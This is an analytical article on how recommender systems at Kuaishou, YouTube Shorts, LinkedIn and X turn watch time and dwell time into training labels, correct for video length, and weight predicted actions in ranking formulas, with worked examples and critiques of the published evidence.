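Wen and colleagues tested this method on WeChat data, in which users finished 45.5% of plays. With two of the three model types, D2Q and watch-time gain ranked plays by watch time less accurately than ordinary regression did. The counterfactual method did better than regression with all three. Wen and colleagues attribute the older methods' poor results to the large number of complete plays. That cannot be the whole explanation, because D2Q also did worse than regression with all three model types on Kuaishou data,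 where users finished only 17.5% of plays.

They also tested how well each method ranked videos by interest. They counted a user as interested if the watch time exceeded the 70th percentile for all plays, or if the user finished a video no longer than that 70th-percentile time. The counterfactual method ranked them best, but it had a built-in advantage because the measure of interest rests on the same theory as the method.

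A one-week live test on a commercial video platform provides more independent evidence. Wen and colleagues gave the old and new systems 5% of traffic each, and average watch time was 2.9% higher with the new system. They report no margin of error, and they again measured success mainly by viewing time.

Counterfactual watch time is also hard to interpret for some videos. A joke may need exactly 15 seconds, and people who enjoyed it might not want a longer version. The log can show that most viewers stayed until the punchline, but any estimate of how much longer they would have watched depends on the model's assumptions about the rewards and costs of watching.

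### Methods since 2025

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has developed its own length-relative method, described in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates how watch times are distributed for groups of users and groups of videos, then learns preferences from each play's position in those distributions. Liu, Han and colleagues report better results than earlier methods both offline and online.

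Other recent work has returned to predicting seconds accurately. Zhao and colleagues explain in *PIT-SUN* that a system like D2Q, which predicts an average rank and converts it into seconds, will generally get the average watch time wrong. For example, there could be two 300-second videos in the length group from the three-video example. Everyone watches the first for 25 seconds, which has a rank of 0.57. Half the viewers leave the second at once, with a rank of 0, and the others stay for 90 seconds, with a rank of 0.95. The second video's average rank is 0.475, which converts to 19 seconds, so D2Q would put the first video ahead even though the second's true average is 45 seconds.

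*PIT-SUN* corrects this by also predicting the ratio of actual watch time to the converted figure. For the second video that ratio is about 2.3, and multiplying 19 seconds by it restores the average of 45. The correction suits a platform that wants to maximise total viewing time. The uncorrected ranking may be better for pleasing as many viewers as possible, since it favours the video that nobody left at once. The effective-view label favours that video even more strongly. With a median of 20.8 seconds, every view of the first video counts as effective, but only half the views of the second do.

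Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, found that video length explains only part of the error in Kuaishou's watch-time predictions. Kuaishou's existing model overestimated watch time for plays that turned out short and underestimated it for plays that turned out long. The same pattern appeared within each of four groups of videos sorted by length. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict interruptions such as a phone call three seconds into a video.

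The method keeps the existing model and multiplies its prediction by a correction factor. A video's length group determines which part of the system calculates the factor, and the calculation also uses other information about the user and the video. Average time spent per device rose by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20% in three live tests at different points in Kuaishou's system, and the company then applied the method to all its traffic.

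## YouTube Shorts' attempt to separate enjoyment from video length

Kuaishou's length-grouped labels correct watch time for video length before a model is trained on it. For Shorts, its short-video feed, YouTube has kept the uncorrected labels and built a model that estimates how much of each label can be explained by video length. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) presented this system, the Factorized Latent Value Model, in *Mend the Measurement Gap* at the RecSys conference that September.

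Chang and colleagues at Google argue that engagement labels measure preference imperfectly. Someone may watch a Short for a long time because they enjoy it or because they are barely paying attention. Someone who leaves early may dislike it, may already have got what they wanted, or may be looking for something else. Moving a cut-off does not solve this problem, because it only sorts the same behaviour differently.

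### Preference as a hidden quantity

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, had worked out this argument for Twitter. They used measurement theory, which social scientists apply to things they cannot observe directly, such as quality of life. In their model, whether a user values a tweet is a hidden yes-or-no variable, and clicks, replies and retweets are evidence about it. A click may come from curiosity and a reply from anger, so some actions are stronger evidence than others.

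To connect the hidden variable to the data, the designer must assume what one action means. Milli and colleagues chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that people do not value the tweets on which they press it. As an invented example, suppose that people press the button on 2% of the tweets they reply to, and on 5% of the replied-to tweets they do not value. Under this assumption, they do not value 40% of the tweets they reply to, because 2% divided by 5% is 40%.

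Twitter's log contains the 2% but not the 5%. Milli and colleagues estimate the missing figure by comparing randomly chosen tweets with ranked ones, which also requires assuming how much more often people value the ranked tweets. They call the estimate rough. Using it, their model treated a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click.

They also declined to judge their model by engagement. If engagement is not the same as value, a rise in engagement cannot show that a model measures value better. The same objection applies to much of the evidence for YouTube's model.

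### One viewing through two paths

The model's targets are still binary or bucketed. They include completion, likes, shares, negative actions, survey answers and watch time, which is sorted into buckets whose boundaries YouTube has not published. When a label is missing, for example because a user has not answered a survey, training ignores it rather than counting it as a 0.

The model predicts each label by combining two paths. The baseline path uses only the video's length, the context of the session and the user's general habits. It has no information about the video's subject, so it cannot tell whether the video suits the user. The latent path starts from everything YouTube knows before the viewing and reduces it to three hidden quantities:

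- Consumption, which accounts for watch time, completion and similar labels.
- Active response, which reflects how likely the user is to react at all.
- Valence, which reflects whether that reaction would be positive or negative.

Active response and valence together account for likes, negative actions and survey answers. If three people finish a video and then one scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike, all three have the same completion label. The like and the dislike are both active responses, but they indicate opposite valences.

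Suppose a keen baker who seldom finishes long videos is shown a 90-second video about bread. The baseline path uses the video's length, the session and the user's habits to predict a 20% chance of completion, or odds of 1 to 4. The latent path multiplies those odds by 4 because the subject suits the user, which raises the prediction to 50%. The model adds the two contributions on a logarithmic scale, which has the same effect as multiplying odds. For a 15-second comedy clip, the baseline path predicts a 70% chance of completion and the latent path leaves the odds unchanged. Ranking by predicted completion would put the comedy clip first, while ranking by the latent path's contribution would put the bread video first.

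The same reasoning applies to likes. If the baker likes only one video in 100, a fourfold increase in the odds brings the chance of a like to about 4%. That is still low, but it is a strong sign of interest from someone who rarely likes anything. YouTube had described a similar adjustment in 2021, in which the recommender gives little weight to a user's shares if they share every video, even those they rate one or two stars.

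The baker finishes the bread video, so the 50% prediction was too low. The main training signal adjusts the latent path to reduce this error but does not change the baseline path. The baseline path learns from a separate penalty that compares its own 20% prediction with the outcome.

YouTube shields the baseline path in this way because the main signal depends only on the combined prediction, and many combinations of the two paths give 50%. A baseline of 20% whose odds the latent path multiplies by 4 fits the outcome just as well as a baseline of 50% that the latent path leaves unchanged. The second combination, however, would imply that the baker has no special interest in bread. Training the baseline path separately makes it predict as much as it can from length, session and habit, so that the latent path has to account only for the rest.

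The separation is not guaranteed, since the latent path also receives the video's length and could still use it. Chang and colleagues checked for this and found that predicted watch time rose with video length, as expected, while the consumption score used for ranking stayed roughly flat.

YouTube combines consumption and valence into one score, which became a main input to the Shorts ranking formula. The score leaves out active response because a user's tendency to react does not indicate whether they would be pleased.

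### Results on Shorts

Chang and colleagues compared the new model with YouTube's existing one. For watch time, they report the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. For the other labels, they use PR-AUC, which is high when a model's top-ranked plays include most of those with the label and few without it. Random guessing scores about the label's share of all plays, so scores for rare actions such as dislikes are very low.

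| Label | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time (lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Like (higher is better) | 0.2522 | 0.3190 |
| Dislike (higher is better) | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Completion (higher is better) | 0.6898 | 0.6722 |

The new model predicted likes much better and completion slightly worse. Its PR-AUC for completion was higher than the existing model's by an average of 0.0032 on videos longer than 60 seconds, but lower by an average of 0.0053 on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues argue that the existing model had benefited from the simple rule that people tend to finish short videos. They take the new pattern as evidence that the new model captures real preference much better.

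The figures do not show that the model measures preference better. Completion is itself an engagement label, and the model predicts it less well for short videos. This may be because the model loses useful detail when it reduces everything about a viewing to a few hidden quantities.

The paper reports how well each path of the finished model predicts on its own, again measured by PR-AUC. It does not include a true ablation, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its parts.

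| Label | Baseline path alone | Latent path alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.3065 | 0.6617 | 0.6722 |
| Skip | 0.1840 | 0.5016 | 0.5100 |
| Like | 0.1860 | 0.0715 | 0.3190 |
| Dislike | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0054 |

For likes, the baseline path alone did better than the latent path alone, probably because people differ so much in how often they like videos. The two together did far better than either. This supports adjusting for habit, but it does not show what would happen without the shield around the baseline path, or with one hidden quantity instead of three.

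In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, with no notable change in the measures YouTube monitors for unwanted side effects. New videos also did more than 2% better at attracting early engagement and reaching a wide audience.

Chang and colleagues give no margin of error and never define the enjoyment metric, which could itself depend on video length. If it resembles valued watch time, YouTube's earlier survey-based measure, it could rise just because the feed contained longer videos, even if people didn't enjoy any of them more. If it counts satisfied survey answers, longer videos would not automatically raise it.

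*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) gives more detail about its measures. It reports satisfied and dissatisfied questionnaire answers separately from watch time and return visits in a seven-day test on a short-video platform, so readers can tell a gain in satisfaction from a gain in viewing.

The Shorts test also replaced the whole scoring model. The new and existing models defined a skip differently, so the comparison between them leaves skips out. The 2.67% therefore measures the effect of the whole change, and the correction for length may account for only part of it.

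### Preferences that a length correction can remove

A correction for length can remove real preferences if people enjoy videos of one length more than another. Suppose 40% of viewers say they are satisfied with 90-second videos and 20% with 15-second ones, whatever the subject. The baseline path predicts survey answers from length, so it would learn both figures. The latent path would have no difference left to explain, and both lengths would receive the same average valence despite the difference in satisfaction.

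YouTube's correction goes further than one that adjusts only watch time. Watch time rises with length partly because a longer video leaves more time to watch, which is a good reason to treat some of the difference as measurement error. Length doesn't mechanically raise the chance of a like or a satisfied survey answer in the same way, so differences in those labels between shorter and longer videos are more likely to reflect what people want.

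The correction may preserve individual tastes, depending on which user habits YouTube feeds into the baseline path. That path can account for a person's taste for long videos if it receives the share of long videos they finish. If it receives only an overall completion rate, the latent path can still learn that taste. The paper does not list these inputs.

Differences in appeal between subjects are easier to preserve, because the baseline path has no information about a video's subject. If viewers like news more than comedy of the same length, the latent path can learn this. But where most news videos are long and most comedy clips are short, as on ShareChat, the baseline path will attribute part of news's appeal to length.

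Liu and colleagues at ByteDance remove differences between lengths more strictly. One of their labels splits videos into length groups, four for example, and ranks each play among the same user's other plays in that group. They prove that this label averages 0.5 in every group, so a user who finishes nearly every long video and swipes away nearly every short one would have the same average for both. *Invariant Feature Learning for Counterfactual Watch-time Prediction in Video Recommendation* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar constraint inside the model by penalising differences in its internal representations across length groups.

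Raw watch time and completion each favour certain video lengths, so leaving length uncorrected also introduces bias. Corrections can work unevenly across lengths too. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* divided Kuaishou's videos into ten length ranges and found that most existing corrections did better than plain regression on videos under 30 seconds but worse on longer ones.

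To find out how much of the length effect to remove, a platform could show people videos of randomly chosen lengths on similar subjects and ask for ratings. If ratings rose with length, removing the whole effect would discard something viewers wanted. Chang and colleagues do not report such a test or the lengths of the videos that the new model recommended.

### Content depth in 13 recommenders

Engagement labels may also miss qualities of the video itself. In August 2026, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, compared 13 recommenders by their "content depth", meaning how far the recommended videos develop and explain a topic. Depth is not a measure of enjoyment, and a viewer may have good reasons to prefer a joke. The rubric has seven levels:

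| Level | Name | What the video mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Affect | Evokes a feeling, through humour or spectacle for example |
| 1 | Point | States an opinion or a label without explaining it |
| 2 | Concept | Explains a single idea |
| 3 | Procedure | Shows how to use a method |
| 4 | Mechanism | Explains causes, conditions or relationships |
| 5 | Judgment | Weighs evidence or competing explanations |
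| 6 | Model | Builds a general principle that applies elsewhere |

The videos come from *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which recorded a week of Kuaishou use by 10,000 volunteers. Deng and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to score about 150,000 videos from their captions, categories and speech transcripts. Five people also scored a test set, and the model gave the same level as the panel for 78% of those videos. The model received no images, so it could give little credit to a silent demonstration. Videos without enough text to score counted as 0 in the comparison of recommenders.

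The engagement measure is recall, the share of a user's held-out interactions that appear in a list of 20 recommendations. The depth score is the average level in the list as a percentage of the maximum level of 6. The table shows random selection and three of the recommenders on the full dataset.

| Recommender | Recall | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.02% | 6.59 |
| BM3 (lowest depth) | 2.41% | 6.70 |
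| MGCN (highest recall) | 2.65% | 6.89 |
| FITMM (highest depth) | 2.41% | 7.59 |

The comparison with random selection does not support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders prefer shallow videos. On the full dataset, all 13 recommenders scored slightly above random selection for depth. On a smaller sample, eight scored above it, four below and one the same. The lists were shallow because the available videos were shallow. The depth levels in a random list of 20 videos add up to about 8 out of a possible 120, and those in FITMM's list add up to about 9.

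Random selection is also not a neutral starting point, because the dataset contains only videos that the volunteers had already come across on Kuaishou. If Kuaishou's recommender had filtered out deeper videos, a random choice from the rest would be shallow too. The study therefore cannot measure how far a commercial feed shifts viewing away from depth.

It is even less informative about particular labels, because all 13 recommenders learned from the same records. The results therefore compare the recommenders' designs, not their targets. Deng and colleagues kept about 99% of the interactions that Shang and colleagues had recorded, while a rule such as "watched at least half" would probably have kept far fewer. The recommenders thus seem to have learned which videos appeared in a user's log, whether the user finished them or swiped away.

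Shang and colleagues also recorded watch time, likes and other reactions, so their data would allow a direct test. A researcher could train the same recommender separately on several labels, such as 20 seconds watched, half the video watched, and a like, and then compare the depth of the recommended lists. Labels that favour longer videos might produce slightly deeper lists, because explanations take time. In their data, videos with longer transcripts tended to score higher for depth, but transcript length accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

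## LinkedIn's cut-off for time spent on a post

Dwell time is how long a post stays open or on screen, including any time the reader looks away. For written posts, it is the closest equivalent to the number of seconds played that a video player records. LinkedIn, a professional social network with about 1.3 billion members, has used cut-offs on dwell time to rank its feed since at least 2020.

### Readers who do not click or comment

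LinkedIn's earlier ranking score was a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a member would click, react, comment or share, according to a LinkedIn passage quoted by Social Media Today. These predictions gave LinkedIn little information about members who read a post without doing any of those things. Clicks could also be misleading, and IMPACT's *LinkedIn's new feed algorithm favors dwell time, a burgeoning SEO metric* gives the example of someone who opens an article and closes it at once. Some writers spread their text over so many lines that the preview showed only the first line, and readers had to click "See more" to find out what the post was about.

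LinkedIn's search engine for posts had a similar problem. People hesitate to like or comment on old posts or posts by strangers, so Yang, Zheng and colleagues measured engagement by reading time (*Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine*, 2024).

LinkedIn's first remedy in the feed was a low cut-off. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* quotes a LinkedIn engineering post of May 2020 that distinguishes time on the feed, which starts when at least half of a post is visible, from time spent on the content after a click. If dwell time fell below a threshold, LinkedIn counted the post as skipped. It used the same threshold for every type of post and did not publish the value. A model predicted the probability of a skip, and LinkedIn lowered each post's score in proportion:

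new score = old score − λ × P(skip),

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Penalising posts for being skipped ranks them in the same order as rewarding them for not being skipped. P(skip) is 1 − P(not skipped), so this formula subtracts λ from every post's score, which doesn't change their order, and adds λ × P(not skipped). RecurPost, a social media software vendor, argues that the formula penalises posts for being skipped and does not reward them for being read. The position of the cut-off matters more than that distinction, because a cut-off of a few seconds, like that of ShareChat's L1PD label, only separates skips from all other views.

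### A separate cut-off for each group of posts

Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LiRank*, describe a second label, "long dwell", which LinkedIn introduced to detect interest from people who read but do nothing else. They report three problems with simpler approaches:

- Dwell time was too noisy for a model to predict well, either in seconds or as a logarithm.
- A fixed cut-off could not adapt as members' habits changed, and cut-offs set by hand were inconsistent.
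- A fixed cut-off could favour content that takes longer to consume, while LinkedIn wanted to promote engaging posts of every type.

LinkedIn's solution is to group views by features such as the post's position in the feed, its content type and the platform (presumably the phone app or the website). A view counts as a long dwell if it lasts longer than a high percentile of views in its group, such as the 90th. LinkedIn remeasures the groups daily. Borisyuk and colleagues do not publish the cut-offs or say whether every group uses the same percentile.

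Position may matter because the first post is already on screen when the app opens, before the member has begun to read. This table illustrates the effect of content type with invented figures for phone views of posts in third position.

| | Text posts | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of dwell time | 20 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Views that pass a fixed cut-off of 30 seconds | 4% | 18% |
| Views that pass the group's own cut-off | 10% | 10% |

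If a member reads a text post for 25 seconds and watches a video for 40 seconds, the text post gets a label of 0 and the video gets a 1 under the fixed cut-off, but the text post gets a 1 and the video gets a 0 under the group cut-offs.

The choice also changes which posts rank well. Suppose an unusually absorbing text post holds 9% of its readers for more than 30 seconds and 20% for more than 20 seconds. An average video ranks above it under the fixed rule, by 18% to 9%, but below it under the group rule, by 10% to 20%.

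As with Kuaishou's labels, the cut-off rises when people stay longer, so daily measurement keeps these shares near 10%. The share of long dwells therefore cannot show whether the feed is improving from year to year, but it can show which of two versions does better in an A/B test if both use the same cut-offs.

LinkedIn's cut-off at the 90th percentile is much higher than the median used for Kuaishou's effective-view labels. Under LinkedIn's rule, a view longer than 85% of the others gets a 0, the same as an instant skip. But the label is only one part of the score, which also includes predicted clicks, likes, comments, shares and votes.

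Borisyuk and colleagues do not name post length among their grouping features. If people read four words a second, a 40-word post takes 10 seconds to finish and would rarely pass a 20-second cut-off, however much its readers liked it. Grouping by content type keeps text posts from competing with videos, but short text posts still compete with long ones.

### Gains in time and visits

Long-dwell prediction raised the total time members spent by 0.8%, time per post by 1% and the number of sessions by 0.2%. If all three figures come from the same test, members viewed about 0.2% fewer posts. Borisyuk and colleagues give no margins of error and do not describe the comparison system, so it is unclear whether percentile cut-offs did better than a fixed one would have.

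These figures measure use, not benefit to readers. The label trains the model to find posts that people spend a long time on, so a rise in time spent mainly confirms that the model works. The rise in sessions is evidence more independent of the label, but people may return to a feed out of habit. Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering at LinkedIn, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that members come to get something done, such as finding a job or learning something. A member who got the same help in less time would be better off, even though time spent would fall.

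LinkedIn's search engine combines long dwell with a measure that does not depend on reading time. A GPT language model labels a post 1 if it is well written and answers the query. LinkedIn then trains a model to predict this label and ranks posts by

score = α × on-topic score + (1 − α) × long-dwell score.

Suppose a two-sentence answer to "how to ask for a raise?" has an on-topic score of 0.9 and a long-dwell score of 0.05, while a rambling post scores 0.5 and 0.3. With α at 0.7, the short answer ranks higher, at 0.65 to 0.44. With α at 0.2, the rambling post ranks higher, at 0.34 to 0.22. LinkedIn chooses α through live experiments and has not given its value. Yang and colleagues report that the new search engine raised both the share of on-topic results and the number of long dwells by more than 10%, but these gains came from the whole redesign.

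### Short reading on a news app

Two studies of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, give reason to doubt that a short reading is a failure. In *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application*, Seki and Yoshida (2018) selected 321 popular pages with very short dwell times from a week of data from July 2017, and one of them judged each page. The title gave enough information on 79% of the pages, matched the text on 77% and brought a photo to mind on 85%. A suitable photo appeared on 65%.

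A headline announcing who won a mayoral election may tell readers all they want to know, and someone who taps on news of an album may only want a larger picture of the musician. Other quick exits suggest disappointment, as when a headline says that one celebrity loved another but the article describes the plot of a film. Seki and Yoshida conclude that about two-thirds of the pages may have satisfied their readers. This is a rough estimate because they did not ask any readers.

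In *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application*, Homma, Seki and colleagues (2020) studied 3.25 million clicks by about 12,000 users in April 2020. About 28% of the clicks led to five seconds or less of reading. The researchers sorted users into four groups by the words in the headlines they had clicked.

| Main interest of the group | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
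| Pop idols and models | 8 seconds |
| Cooking and lifestyle | 13 seconds |
| Entertainment | 22 seconds |
| Politics and national news, including Covid-19 | 27 seconds |

A 20-second cut-off would count a typical reading as a success in the last two groups and a failure in the first two. Article length does not explain the pattern, since the cooking articles tended to be long. If LinkedIn's content types are formats such as text and video rather than subjects, its groups would not remove such a difference.

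Homma and colleagues then described each user's interests twice, once from the short readings alone and once from the longer ones alone. For 31% of users, the two descriptions fell into different interest groups. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because a user with the minimum of 30 clicks would have only about eight short readings. Removing the short readings from users' full histories shifted 78% of the histories in the same direction, away from pictures of idols and towards politics, which chance is less likely to explain. A recommender that ignored short readings would therefore underestimate some people's interest in particular subjects.

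The evidence that these users were satisfied is weaker. Homma and colleagues infer satisfaction from people's continued use of the app, but they sampled only people who had used it for at least five days, which excludes anyone who gave up sooner.

Long readings may still be good evidence of interest. Homma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which treating readings of more than 52 seconds as a sign of liking improved estimates of readers' preferences. The Gunosy results are therefore a stronger objection to LinkedIn's skip penalty than to its long-dwell label. Most views of any post get a 0 for long dwell, so the label puts a post at a disadvantage only if a smaller share of its views are long than is the case for competing posts. A skip penalty directly lowers the score of a post that people understand at a glance, such as news of a colleague's promotion, although predicted likes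 may offset the penalty.

### When other writers' posts get longer

Because the cut-off depends on how long people spend on other posts, fewer of a writer's readers may pass it even if they read her work just as they did before. Suppose the cut-off for text posts is 20 seconds and 15% of her readers pass it. Other writers then lengthen their posts, people spend 25% more time on them, and the cut-off rises to 25 seconds. If her readers leave at a constant rate, about 9% will now pass.

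She can get back to 15% by holding her readers 25% longer. If every writer does the same, the posts return to their original order and members spend more time on each. A fixed cut-off of 20 seconds would also put pressure on her, since her rivals' success rates would rise. That pressure would ease once most readers stayed for 20 seconds, because holding them longer would add nothing. But a percentile cut-off that LinkedIn measures daily keeps rising as long as people are willing to read more.

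Padding a post increases the time people spend on it only if they read the added text. On Gunosy, the correlation between a page's length and its median dwell time was 0.60 for politics but 0.25 for technology, so longer posts might gain more on some subjects than on others. However, these correlations are across different pages and do not show whether lengthening a particular page would increase its dwell time.

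LinkedIn keeps its cut-offs secret, so writers cannot aim for an exact number of seconds. After the 2020 change, Search Engine Journal gave marketers the more general advice to write posts that hold people's attention for a long time. It is not known how many followed this advice, or whether those who did wrote longer posts or better ones.

### LinkedIn's new ranking model

LinkedIn has since replaced its ranking model but kept the long-dwell label. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines long dwell as time above a threshold that depends on the type of post. It does not mention percentiles, feed position or daily measurement. LinkedIn may have simplified the rule, or the paper may give a shortened description of it.

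LinkedIn also found that someone who spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a visit is more likely to do so on the next ones. The label therefore partly reflects how much time a person has that day. Grouping posts by type does not correct this. The model could also learn to predict the time spent on one post from the time spent on others in the same visit, but in live use it has to rank the posts before the person reads any of them. LinkedIn solved this problem by shuffling the order of posts within each visit during training.

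LinkedIn also reduces the volume of its training data by keeping only one in ten views that did not lead to a click. This discards most cases where people read a post without clicking, which the long-dwell label was meant to capture, though a feed of this size still leaves many examples.

In A/B tests, the new model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, with no significant change for new members. These gains come from replacing the whole model, so they do not show the effect of the dwell-time cut-off.

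In March 2026 LinkedIn confirmed that its model predicts clicks, skips and long dwells as well as likes, comments and shares, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026). RecurPost found no published weights for these predictions and no statement on whether the 2020 skip penalty is still in use. The 2025 posts and papers it lists cover other topics, such as how LinkedIn finds candidate posts and limits artificial engagement.

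Jurka said in August 2026 that the feed still treats a predicted skip as a negative signal, and that the weights differ for each member. Someone preparing for a job interview has less use for posts that invite comments than a marketer who wants to be noticed, so the same long dwell time may count for more in one feed than in another. Human reviewers and an AI tool also check the posts LinkedIn retrieves against written quality policies. Under these policies, a post can qualify as timely or insightful regardless of how long people spend reading it.

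## The cut-offs in X's published ranking formula

Unlike LinkedIn, Twitter disclosed the weights in its ranking formula, publishing them in 2023, a few months before it became X, along with the code behind its For You feed. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. Twitter's model predicted the probability of each of ten things a user might do with a post, and the ranking score was a weighted sum of those probabilities.

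The table combines the positive weights, most of which Social Media Today describes in words, with the negative ones from the software vendor PostEverywhere.

| What the user might do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply, with the author then engaging with the reply | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
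| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 |
| Give negative feedback, for example by muting the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

Eight of these are events that either happen or do not. Only the two-minute stay and the half-watched video have a cut-off that Twitter had to choose.

### Two posts and one moved cut-off

Suppose the model scores two posts for the same user. One starts a long discussion, and the other is a joke in a short video. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the six other predictions.

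| Prediction | Weight | Discussion | Joke video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% (adds 0.010) | 6% (adds 0.030) |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% (adds 0.027) | 0.3% (adds 0.0405) |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 0.5% (adds 0.050) | 0.1% (adds 0.010) |
| Watch half of the video | 0.005 | no video | 50% (adds 0.0025) |
| Score | | 0.087 | 0.083 |

The discussion ranks first because of the two-minute stay. If Twitter lowered that cut-off to 30 seconds, and the user had a 0.8% chance of staying that long in either conversation, the term would add 0.080 to each post's score. The joke would then rank first, with 0.153 to the discussion's 0.117, although neither the user nor the posts had changed.

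The lower cut-off also makes the term larger. The average probability for the two posts rises from 0.3% to 0.8%, so Twitter would have to cut the weight from 10 to 3.75 to keep the term's average contribution the same. With that weight, the joke still leads by 0.103 to 0.067. No weight on the 30-second label could rank the discussion first again, because both posts now have the same probability for that label and the joke is ahead on everything else.

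Moving the half-video cut-off would have had far less effect. Even certainty that a user would watch half of a video added only 0.005 to its score, the same as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a like. In the three-video example from the first section, the half-watched label gave the 15-second video a success rate of 78% and the 300-second video 0.7%. Under Twitter's weights, that gap changes their relative scores by only about 0.004, the same as a 0.8-percentage-point difference in the chance of a like.

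### Reading the weights

Each weight in the list is multiplied by the probability of an action, so the weights alone don't show how much each action adds to a post's score. A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but people like posts far more often than they reply to them. For the discussion in the example, a like is ten times as probable as a reply, so the reply term adds 2.7 times as much as the like term.

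The same mistake spread after X published new weights in August 2026. Because a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes. If the chance of a report is 1 in 100,000, the report term subtracts about 0.002 from the score. Raising the chance of a like by half a percentage point would offset that. According to comments in X's code, the weights also allow for how often people usually take each action, since a rare action needs a large weight to influence the score.

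A cut-off affects a weight in the same way, because a stricter cut-off makes success rarer. The two-minute stay had a weight of 10, 20 times that of a like, but we can't tell from the weight alone whether Twitter valued long stays highly or was compensating for how few users stay for two minutes.

A change in weight is easier to interpret when the action's definition has not changed. The August 2026 weights cut the reply from 13.5 to 5, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes, while the like stayed at 0.5. The chance of a reply therefore counts for less, relative to the chance of a like, than it did in 2023. The one exception is that when the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, bringing it to 20.

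### Whether the 2023 formula used dwell time

Narayanan wrote that Twitter did not appear to predict implicit actions, such as whether a user would dwell on a tweet. He approved of this because a system that rewards such actions promotes content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never choose to share it. *Insights into Twitter Recommendation System* (2023), however, treats the same formula's two-minute term as dwell time and calls it the only implicit signal available.

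The disagreement comes from two meanings of dwell. Narayanan defined it as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, which nothing in the 2023 formula predicts. The formula does predict dwell in an opened conversation, through the two-minute term. That term requires a deliberate click, but after the click it measures only how long the user stays. LinkedIn also distinguished dwell in the feed from dwell after a click in 2020.

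Narayanan's broader statement about implicit actions is therefore too strong. Both the half-video term and the two-minute term are implicit signals. His worry applies only partly to the two-minute term. Slowing down to look at a shocking picture does not trigger it, but opening the replies and reading an ugly argument for two minutes does.

Twitter changed how this term worked soon after publishing the formula. The earlier version, which BestHub reproduces, predicted the probability that the user would open the conversation and like or reply, and the probability that the user would open it and stay for two minutes. It counted only the larger probability, with a weight of 11. The later version counts both, with weights of 11 and 10 respectively. If the probabilities were 1% and 1.5%, the earlier version would add 0.165 and the later one 0.26. Under the earlier version, lowering the two-minute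 cut-off would have had no effect on a post until the chance of staying exceeded the chance of a like or reply.

### Value, strategy and noise

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse how a platform should weight different behaviours when creators respond to the weights. They compare behaviours by three properties:

- how well the behaviour indicates that the user values the content
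- how hard it is for creators to manipulate
- how much error there is in predicting it.

In their model, users benefit when more weight goes to behaviours that reflect value and that the platform can predict accurately, while creators benefit when it goes to those that reflect value and are hard to manipulate. The two groups can therefore want different weights. For example, putting more weight on a behaviour that is easy to predict and manipulate might suit users better than creators.

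A platform can apply the same test to two cut-offs for one behaviour. Staying in a conversation for two minutes is probably better evidence of interest than staying for 30 seconds, since fewer people do it by accident. It may also be harder to manipulate. A teasing first line can hold someone for 30 seconds, but holding them for two minutes usually takes replies worth reading or a quarrel. The half-video label is easier to manipulate, since a creator can just shorten the video.

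A lower cut-off is easier to predict accurately because the model has more successes to learn from. Suppose it learns from 100,000 showings of posts like the joke. If 0.1% of them meet the two-minute cut-off, the model has about 100 successes, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 10%. If 0.8% meet the 30-second cut-off, it has about 800, and chance would typically change that number by only 3.5%. A stricter cut-off can therefore be better evidence of value but harder to predict, so a designer needs to choose the weight and the cut-off together.

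### Video length and dwell in the 2026 code

X has since replaced the 2023 ranking model with one called Phoenix, which it adapted from the Grok language model. It released code for the new system in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The new score is still a weighted sum of predictions, but by August it included about 60 of them.

One term in X's ranking formula is a "video quality view". The scoring code reproduced in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* confirms that its weight applies only if the video meets a minimum duration. The cut-off depends on the video's length rather than on how much of it someone watches, so a video below the minimum gets nothing from this term, however many people would watch it to the end.

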